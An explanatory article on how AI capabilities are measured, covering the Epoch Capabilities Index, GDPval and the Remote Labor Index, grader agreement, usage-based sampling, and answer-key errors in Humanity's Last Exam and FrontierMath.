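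### What a single score hides

The formula represents each model's ability with a single number. If a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model that scores 73% in maths and 27% in coding would get an ECI of 150, and so would a model with the reverse scores. The formula would predict 50% for both models on both benchmarks, which is off by 23 percentage points each time. It would treat the difference between a model that is good at maths and one that is good at coding as noise.

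Real models also improve unevenly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives benchmark results for Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2. Scores rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on a coding benchmark and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. A single score for general capability would not show where the model had improved.

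Epoch publishes separate scores for maths and software engineering, calculated from the relevant benchmarks in the main index. A model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 is better at maths than its other results would suggest. But the separate scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths or at programming because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

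Epoch had to build its cybersecurity score differently because the general index contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks". It added 34 and fitted a new version of the index. So a model's general ECI includes almost no direct evidence about one of the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The general score also doesn't measure safeguards. Anthropic releases one underlying model both as Fable 5.2, with strong protections against misuse, and as Mythos 5.2, which organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply to use. The two would probably have similar general scores despite carrying different risks.

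The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Epoch looks for diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used benchmarks. It leaves out those that rank models by head-to-head contests, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, revised its rival index twice in a week in September 2026, removing a saturated science test and adding new tests. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 66 to 53 and GPT-6 Astra from 61 to 53, so a five-point lead became a tie without any change in the models. Epoch's method allows for the difficulty of new benchmarks, so it should avoid a general drop like this one, but adding tests that suit one company's models could still change the order.

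Developers can influence the scores too. They may report only flattering results, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than they appear.

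### How much the scores have in common

A single score summarizes a model well if models that do better on one benchmark also do better on nearly all the others. Epoch's own analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, suggests that this is only partly true. "Claudiness" is a second pattern in the scores, named after Anthropic's Claude models. For this reason, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human baselines* scores each model on four abilities instead of one.

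People fit the single scale even less well. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark's difficulty in the index reflects how hard it is for AI models. Some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for models, and ARC-AGI-3 was an extreme case when it came out. Even if a model had a higher ECI than some group of people, it might not be able to do everything they can.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks also correlated strongly with a measure of their general capability. A company could therefore train a more capable model, see its safety scores rise and claim progress on safety without having worked on it. The paper calls this kind of claim "safetywashing".

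That finding doesn't extend to every newer safety benchmark. Li and colleagues compared four agent benchmarks and found that their rankings of the models hardly agreed. If the benchmarks had mainly reflected general capability, the rankings would have been much the same. The sample is small, but the disagreement suggests that a high ECI is a poor guide to how safely an agent behaves.

Epoch's case for the index is strongest for tracking the pace of progress over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that a longer series can reveal changes of pace and keep researchers from depending on any one benchmark. Scores on the index range from about 54 to above 160. A model with a much higher score will beat one with a much lower score on almost any test, whatever their particular strengths. The leading models are often within two or three points of each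 other, so differences in their particular strengths can matter more than the gap in their scores.

However, a shared factor does not prove that the benchmarks measure ability in real work, because scores could also rise together if developers train for the same kinds of test. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would make the index more precise without correcting this. To check whether a higher ECI means better work, evaluators need evidence from outside the index, such as how models perform on tasks that people are paid to do. Anthropic has adapted the index for its own use with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the third-party notes *Epoch AI*.

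## GDPval and usage records: testing the work that people give to AI

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well models do paid work. Professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, and others in the same occupation compared the models' results with human ones. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported that graders judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. At about the same time, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found in *Remote Labor Index* that the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects. This gap needs explaining because both benchmarks test paid, computer-based work.

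### How OpenAI chose the tasks

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and looked in each for the five mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. GPT-4o labelled each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. The final 44 occupations, which include software developers, film editors and social workers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

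The people who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and at least three reviewers checked each task. The published results come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI released to the public. Half of the 220 would take a professional five hours or less, and the longest would take 100 hours.

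One task is for an audio technician who works with a touring band. The model has to draw a one-page plan of the stage that shows each musician's microphones, amplifiers and monitors, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The request is detailed enough to specify that the drummer's monitor should be at about the 10 o'clock position.

### What the scores mean

Graders saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the work, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

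Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score, 47.6%. It did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. So the top-scoring model doesn't necessarily make the fewest factual mistakes.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. OpenAI asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human version.

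Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first and redoing the task if the result wasn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do a task, and reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes. GPT-5 took under five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time with review and any rework is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than a professional, but the time saved falls to about 11% when the professional checks its work and redoes the tasks it fails. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would on average have finished sooner without the model. The formula leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. It also assumes that the professional redoes failed tasks from scratch,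 which makes the model look less useful than it might be.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives OpenAI's own figures: GPT-5.5 wins or ties 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Graders therefore preferred the professional's version to GPT-5.5's in about 15% of comparisons, which doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 could do 85% of anyone's job. Some of that 15% is probably disagreement between graders, so there may be little room left for improvement. The score tables that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 do not include GDPval.

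### Independent runs

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because testers can compare a model's work with a strong model's output instead of a human's. Artificial Analysis does something similar. It gives models the 220 public tasks, along with web access and a computer, and compares their results with each other. It then uses these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, in which the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

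In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 (1866 points), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) were effectively tied for first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, since the margins of error are about 26 points either way. The scale fixes one setting of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over it means graders should prefer Opus 5.5's work about 82% of the time. No professional has a rating on this scale, so it can't show how the models compare with people.

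How GPT-6 Astra compares with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on the tasks tested. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on an earlier version of this test, but about 90 points above it on AA-Briefcase, a set of tasks from simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, and its presentation rating on AA-Briefcase was also lower than Sol's. Astra may have scored lower on the GDPval tasks because it spends less effort on polish, which matters more when the whole task is to produce one or two documents.

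Artificial Analysis added its version of GDPval to version 4.0 of its general index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By version 5.0.1, it had removed the test from the index and was reporting it separately, and AA-Briefcase carried the most weight in the index's knowledge work section.

### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval covers only some of the work that people can do at a computer. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. A model might write a good report for a social worker, but GDPval doesn't test whether it could interview the family.

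The share of work that GDPval covers depends a lot on how finely we divide that work. The 220 public tasks involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities, or 63%, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that OpenAI counted, or 14%. The method for choosing occupations also favours large and well-paid ones in the United States.

The model gets full instructions at the start, whereas an employee often has to work out what a manager wants. To test how much this matters, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Graders judged 89% of the original prompts to be about as clear as real requests, but an equally clear request is still easier for an employee who knows the company and can ask a colleague.

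The model also gets only one chance to submit its work. A manager might send back a spreadsheet with comments and get a good one an hour later. Leaving out this exchange can make a model look worse than it would be in practice. It also means the test doesn't measure whether the model responds sensibly to criticism.

Better elicitation also raises scores. OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, had it produce four versions, and used another copy of the model to pick the best. The new prompt raised its win rate by five percentage points, but 64% of its PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%.

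### Why the Remote Labor Index is so much lower

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index from work freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 people through the freelance platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. They added some commissioned projects and others found online. After cleaning, they had 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. They keep 230 of these private to prevent contamination.

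Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it met the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The best agent's 2.5% amounts to about six projects. That result is from October 2025, so we can infer little from it about the agents of late 2026. But it was well below GDPval's 47.6%, even though both tests used models from the same period.

Part of the difference comes from task length. The median project on the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks. On GDPval, models win less often as tasks get longer.

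The projects also involve different skills. Mazeika and colleagues included a lot of design, audio and video work, arguing that earlier agent benchmarks had concentrated on software, research and writing, where models already do relatively well. They describe GDPval as a test of skills that many professions share, such as writing and web search. That description is somewhat too narrow, since GDPval also includes video and engineering design files, but most of its tasks are closer to writing an office document than to making a 3D animation.

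The standard for success also differs. A GDPval grader picks the better of two pieces of work, so a flawed document can win if the other one is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, a single unusable part can make a client reject the whole project. If an agent did each of a project's ten parts acceptably 70% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would get all ten right less than 3% of the time. Such an agent could be useful for most of the parts and still almost never finish a project alone.

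The selection of projects may have lowered the result further. Of Upwork's 64 categories of work, the researchers considered 43 suitable and ended up with 23. Models tend to be good at programming, but the researchers excluded back-end software development because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the project's web platform. GDPval has roughly the opposite bias, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions. It is therefore the better guide to whether a model can help a professional with a piece of work, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to measuring whether a model could replace the freelancer.

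### Marking work that has no single right answer

Neither test has an answer key in the ordinary sense. There are many good ways to draw a stage plan, and experts can disagree about which is better. GDPval measures this disagreement by giving each grader's verdict a value: 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their values. These are the figures for GDPval and two other tests:

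| Test | Whose judgments were compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Two human experts | 71% |
| GDPval | A human expert and a model | 66% |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | Above 94% |
| ExpertLongBench | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Cohen's kappa of 0.81–0.89 |

GDPval graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, which is not very high, since two graders choosing winners at random would agree 50% of the time. At that level of agreement, individual grading errors average out over 1,980 comparisons, but any single verdict is unreliable.

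The Remote Labor Index's 94% agreement between evaluators is much less impressive than it looks, because nearly every project failed and evaluators could agree simply by failing nearly everything. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The figure therefore gives little idea of how well evaluators would agree once agents produced more borderline work.

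#### Models as graders

OpenAI trained a model to grade GDPval because human experts are slow and expensive. The model agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so its margin over the 50% expected by chance was about a quarter smaller than theirs. It also agreed with experts less often when it graded capable OpenAI models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and other research has found that models often favour their own answers. OpenAI still recommends using human experts, and it marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable by the model, some because they needed internet access.

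Artificial Analysis used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as a judge in its first version of the test, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a switch to a panel of models. A panel makes it harder for one company's models to benefit from a judge in the same family, but it doesn't help if all the judges share a weakness, such as favoring reports that look good over ones that are correct.

Grading is also least reliable for the strongest models, which are usually the ones people most want to compare. OpenAI found that both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

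#### Expert rubrics

Experts can also write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses such rubrics for 11 kinds of task, including summarising legal cases and writing clinical notes. A lawyer's summary, for example, must identify the cause of action, its legal basis and the remedy the plaintiff wants. Writing the rubric for that task took more than 10 hours of expert work.

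To mark an answer, one model extracts what it says about each item in the rubric, and another compares this with an expert's reference answer. Precision is the share of items where the reference supports what the model wrote, and recall is the share where the model included what the reference says. The F1 score combines them as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 80% precision and 50% recall would score about 62%. The best of 11 models, all from early 2025 or earlier, averaged 26.8%. But models wrote something relevant to more than 67% of the required items, so a reader who checked only whether each topic was covered would have greatly overrated the answers.

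The high kappa values for ExpertLongBench measure agreement between two models that marked the same answers. It therefore matters little which of the two does the marking, but a lawyer or doctor might not agree with either. Marking answers against an expert's reference can also penalise a correct point that the expert left out.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with points for things a good reply should do and deductions for harmful or misleading content. GPT-4.1 grades the replies against each criterion. HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, has 525 tasks. OpenAI reports scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on this version. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because a long reply has more chances to meet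 a criterion.

The way testers combine the criteria can greatly affect how capable a model appears. GDP.pdf, which tests models with questions about long professional documents, has about 13 criteria per task, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Astra passed on 31% of attempts, according to Artificial Analysis. A model that met each criterion 91% of the time would pass about as often if its mistakes were independent.

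Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for the Remote Labor Index but dropped them because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Rubrics seem better suited to clinical notes and legal summaries, where experts can list most of what matters, than to logos or animations.

#### Using existing judges

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests testing models in settings where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Epoch proposes similar tests in which models try to publish a law review article, win a best paper award, or win a short-story contest.

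An advantage of this is that nobody designed the standards with AI in mind. But the Olympiad is an unusually favourable case, with definite problems and decades of practice at marking them. Peer review is much less consistent. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Each committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A single acceptance would therefore be weak evidence about a model, and an evaluator who submitted hundreds of papers to get a reliable average would take up a lot of reviewers' time.

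### What people actually ask for

GDPval's tasks come from a list of occupations. Evaluators could instead draw test tasks from what people actually use models for. The main obstacle is privacy, which OpenAI and Anthropic have handled by using models to read users' conversations.

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Software removed personal details, and a model then labelled messages by topic, type of request and whether they were about work. The researchers never read the messages. To check the model's labelling, they compared it with human labels on a separate, public set of conversations.

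Anthropic's Economic Index began with a system called Clio. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then software groups similar summaries and the model describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, because these could identify someone. For the index, Anthropic also matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET to compare the use of its Claude models with the work people do in different occupations.

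The ChatGPT study found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages over about the same period, and requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. GDPval therefore has no tasks like most consumer uses of ChatGPT, such as asking for advice about a recipe or an exercise plan. HealthBench is closer to those uses.

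Programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages, compared with more than a third of Claude conversations in Anthropic's 2025 reports. The companies counted differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A test that copied the mix of requests from one company's product would poorly represent how people use the other's.

Anthropic distinguishes automation, where a user hands Claude a task, from augmentation, where the user works through it with Claude. In August 2025 automation led for the first time, with 49% of conversations against 47%. By November augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. Use also became more varied, as the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in November to 19% in February 2026. Some of this may be because programmers moved to other Anthropic products, rather than because they changed what they do.

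### Should evaluators sample from real use?

Sampling test tasks from usage records keeps the test in proportion to actual use. If a quarter of requests are about writing, a quarter of the test will be too, and the average score gives some indication of the quality that users typically get. Evaluators can also draw a new sample every few months as use changes. Companies can sample from their own employees' work in the same way, as OpenAI does with records of its research tasks.

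Rare harms are the main problem. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 involves a serious attempt to make a weapon. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing no such attempt, and a sample would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Even if the test included one, it would have a negligible effect on the average score, though a single success may matter more than slight improvements to thousands of emails.

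A company can search all its conversations for misuse instead of taking a random sample, but it has to know what to look for, and careful misusers will disguise their requests. The privacy rules make misuse harder for anyone else to find. Clio's minimum group size protects individuals but also removes unusual behaviour from the published results, so outside evaluators mostly see the common uses.

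Usage records also depend on what people believe a model can do. Someone who asked a model to edit a video in 2024 and got nothing useful probably stopped asking, so the records would contain few such requests even if later models could do it well. Freelance projects avoid this problem because clients pay for an animation whether or not AI can make one. Patwardhan and colleagues say they started from occupations for a similar reason, to include areas where people were only beginning to use AI. But O\*NET describes jobs as people do them now, so it will miss work that becomes possible only because of AI.

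## Humanity's Last Exam: writing and checking questions that few experts can answer

GDPval needs expert graders because its tasks have no single right answer. Each of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam has a short answer that a program can compare with an answer key, so marking doesn't require experts. But errors in the key make the scores less accurate, and very few people can tell whether the key is right on questions this specialised.

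The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because MMLU had become too easy for leading models. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription. Maths makes up 41% of the exam, and biology, medicine and chemistry together make up 18%. About three quarters of the questions require an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice.

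### How the organisers collected the questions

Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

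Contributors submitted each question with its answer and a worked solution. Software tested the question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, before any reviewer saw it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to succeed, in case it had guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

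Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated the questions and suggested improvements. The organisers and a group of reviewers they had trained chose the final questions, keeping some in a private set. But reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, and concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines. After release, the organisers ran a "bug bounty", inviting the public to report serious mistakes that the reviews had missed.

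### From 8% to 40%

These are some of the scores on the original questions:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| o1 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% |

The first two come from Phan and colleagues. Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 come from the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors published in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The last two come from *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues, a study by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It dates from February 2026, so it doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

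The low starting scores were partly a result of how the questions were selected. The organisers had used o1 to reject questions it answered correctly, so it had already failed most of the exam once. Its 8% score largely reflects questions it got right on another try. But the questions were also hard for Claude 4 Sonnet, which was released after the exam and so was not used to select them. It scored only 7.8%.

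Models released after the exam could have trained on the public questions, which is one reason the organisers keep a private set. Phan and colleagues caution that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but not the ability to do research independently.

### Why the filter concentrates wrong answers

Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. When a model answers such a question correctly, its answer doesn't match the key, so the software marks the answer wrong and keeps the question.

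Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. If models always fail those 50 and correctly answer 70% of the 950 sound questions, 285 sound questions survive along with the 50 faulty ones. Wrong keys then make up 15% of the surviving questions. If *w* is the share of drafts with wrong keys and *s* is the share of sound questions that models answer, the general formula is:

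share of survivors with wrong keys = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*))

With *w* fixed at 5%, the results are:

| Sound questions that models answer | Surviving questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row, so the test gets worse only because the models get better. As models improve, the same method of collecting questions becomes less reliable.

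About 19% of the attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam passed the filter. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, about 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed would have had wrong keys. This is a rough estimate, because contributors may have tried several versions of a question and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000. Still, a test can end up with a high share of wrong keys even if its contributors rarely make mistakes.

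A model may match the wrong answer key on a faulty question by making the same mistake as the contributor. The software then rejects the question, which removes some errors, particularly those based on common misconceptions.

The contributors' incentives worked in the other direction. A contributor who made a mistake would see every model fail, just as if the question were very good. Contributors could also revise a question and try again, and each revision was another chance to introduce an error that would get the question past the models.

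The organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. This was sensible for a test of expertise, but the remaining questions are harder for an outsider to check.

The automatic marking can't correct any of this, because o3-mini, the AI model that judges whether an answer matches the key, is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

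FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published research. It combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted. These fields make up less than a fifth of the exam, so the figure may not apply to the rest.

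The organisers had run their own audits before release, in which students from leading American universities solved samples of the questions in full. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with common faults, such as answers that depended on rounding. The second audit, on a new sample, found an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. Each sample had 300 questions according to Phan and colleagues, but 200 according to the *Nature* paper.

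In response to FutureHouse, Humanity's Last Exam also reports a review in which several experts checked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and disagreement was found on about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, when a question counted as disputed if even one reviewer disagreed with the answer key. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they treated a single dissenting reviewer.

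The organisers argue that a single reviewer is often not enough. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an important fact or a decades-old paper that the others had missed. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for proof of a definite answer has misunderstood them.

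The point about single reviewers is persuasive, so FutureHouse's figure may be somewhat too high. The other arguments are harder to reconcile with the organisers' statement that every question on the exam has an answer that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If an answer depends on one person's laboratory experience, another expert may be unable to tell whether the question is deep or mistaken.

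Even by the organisers' lowest figure, if the answer key were wrong for all the disputed questions, a model that knew every correct answer would score only about 85%. Faulty automatic checks create a similar ceiling in coding tests. The organisers plan a regularly updated edition, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to use once models reach the ceiling of the original.

### A corrected edition

Zhai and colleagues tried to check all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted the question eight times. Alibaba's own reviewers then decided whether to accept the question. When a faulty question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal reviewers chose one or combined them.

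The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the total, but not all of them had wrong answers. Some revisions only fixed the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and others corrected formatting. Many uncertain questions were in engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers attempted no repairs because they could not reliably determine what was correct.

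One of the answers Zhai and colleagues revised was to a computer science question about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece, which saves time. The question was what share of the draft the larger model would accept if both models were the same. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer hardware introduces tiny numerical differences between drafting and checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. But an engineer who had watched such a system run might reasonably have given the original answer. The question was probably too vague about whether it concerned the algorithm or a real machine.

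The researchers then tested models on the original and corrected exams. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer they had changed.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
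| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. This implies that the repaired questions make up about the same share of the exam, or roughly 650 questions.

The five models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 falls from 7 points to 5, while DeepSeek V3.2's lead over Grok 4.1 grows from 5 points to 7. The original exam was therefore more reliable for ranking these models than for measuring their knowledge.

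Grok 4.1 scores 43% on the repaired questions but, judging by the figures, only about 24% on the others. The filter probably explains this gap. It kept out fairly easy questions unless their answer keys were wrong, and models can get those questions right once someone corrects the keys.

Scores may also have risen because the reviewers, who had seen the models' answers, tended to defer to them when correcting the key. Zhai and colleagues say that the models only assisted and that experts made the decisions, but the scores alone can't rule out such deference. Having experts correct the questions without seeing any model's answers would be a stronger test. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, though Qwen3-Max's gain of 8.2 points was similar to its competitors' gains.

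The corrections also made GPT-5.2 look less overconfident. Models state how confident they are in each answer, and the calibration error measures how far this confidence is from their accuracy. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, which means that many of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were right. On the whole exam, it fell only from 45 to 36. Most of the measured overconfidence was therefore real, though some of it came from errors in the answer key.

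Reviewers could also find errors with little effort by looking for questions where models confidently give an answer that contradicts the answer key. This won't catch errors where the models and the contributor share a misconception.

### FrontierMath: errors in 42% of the problems

Checking can fail even in mathematics, which should be one of the easier subjects because experts can usually settle a dispute by going through the proof. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, is an example. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. A model submits its answer as a short computer program, which software checks automatically.

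Earlier human reviews had found errors in about one FrontierMath problem in 20, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores.

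The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors were about as common in Tier 4, the hardest group, as in the other tiers. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal, compared with 128 of the other 300.

Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 led on the corrected Tier 4 with 88%. If correct answers to all 19 faulty problems in the old Tier 4 were marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored at most 62%. Readers of the old scores might therefore have concluded that much of Tier 4 was still too hard for the best models, when some of the unsolved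 problems could not be solved as written.

It is unclear how much of the jump from 5% to 42% comes from better reviewing and how much from a broader definition of an error. But the AI-assisted review clearly found flaws that human reviewers had missed. This is encouraging, because models can check every question without fatigue. It also means that test designers increasingly depend on the models they are trying to measure, and an error that the models don't detect may stay in the test.

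### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute writes questions differently. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen divide its process into five steps in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. The institute's questions are open-ended, with typical answers of 100 to 400 words.

Writers first draft questions that matter for a particular risk. They consider who might ask each question and what a correct answer from a model would imply. A question for a layperson might contain a common misconception, while one for a specialist might combine several fields. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that writers often make questions too much like exam questions and not enough like real requests. The questions should be original, so that a model can't simply recall the answer.

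Next, the writers prepare marking guidance that defines correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. The guidance has to match the question. For example, if a full answer needs two items from a list, the question must ask for two. People or models then answer the questions, and the writers revise the questions, usually over two or three rounds. These trials are much more likely to reveal an ambiguous question than a five-minute review. If markers struggle to apply the guidance, it needs more work.

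The third step is elicitation. The institute tries different prompts and tools on one part of the question set and uses the best combination on another part, so that it doesn't tune a model to the questions used to score it. It does this separately for each model, because a prompt that helps one may not help another. Each model usually answers every question five times, and the institute averages the marks.

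The fourth step is to build an automated grader and compare its marks with those of experts, who typically have PhDs. The institute measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa, and usually gets 0.75 to 0.90. When a model is much stronger than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically mark 50 of its answers for each question set to check the grader again.

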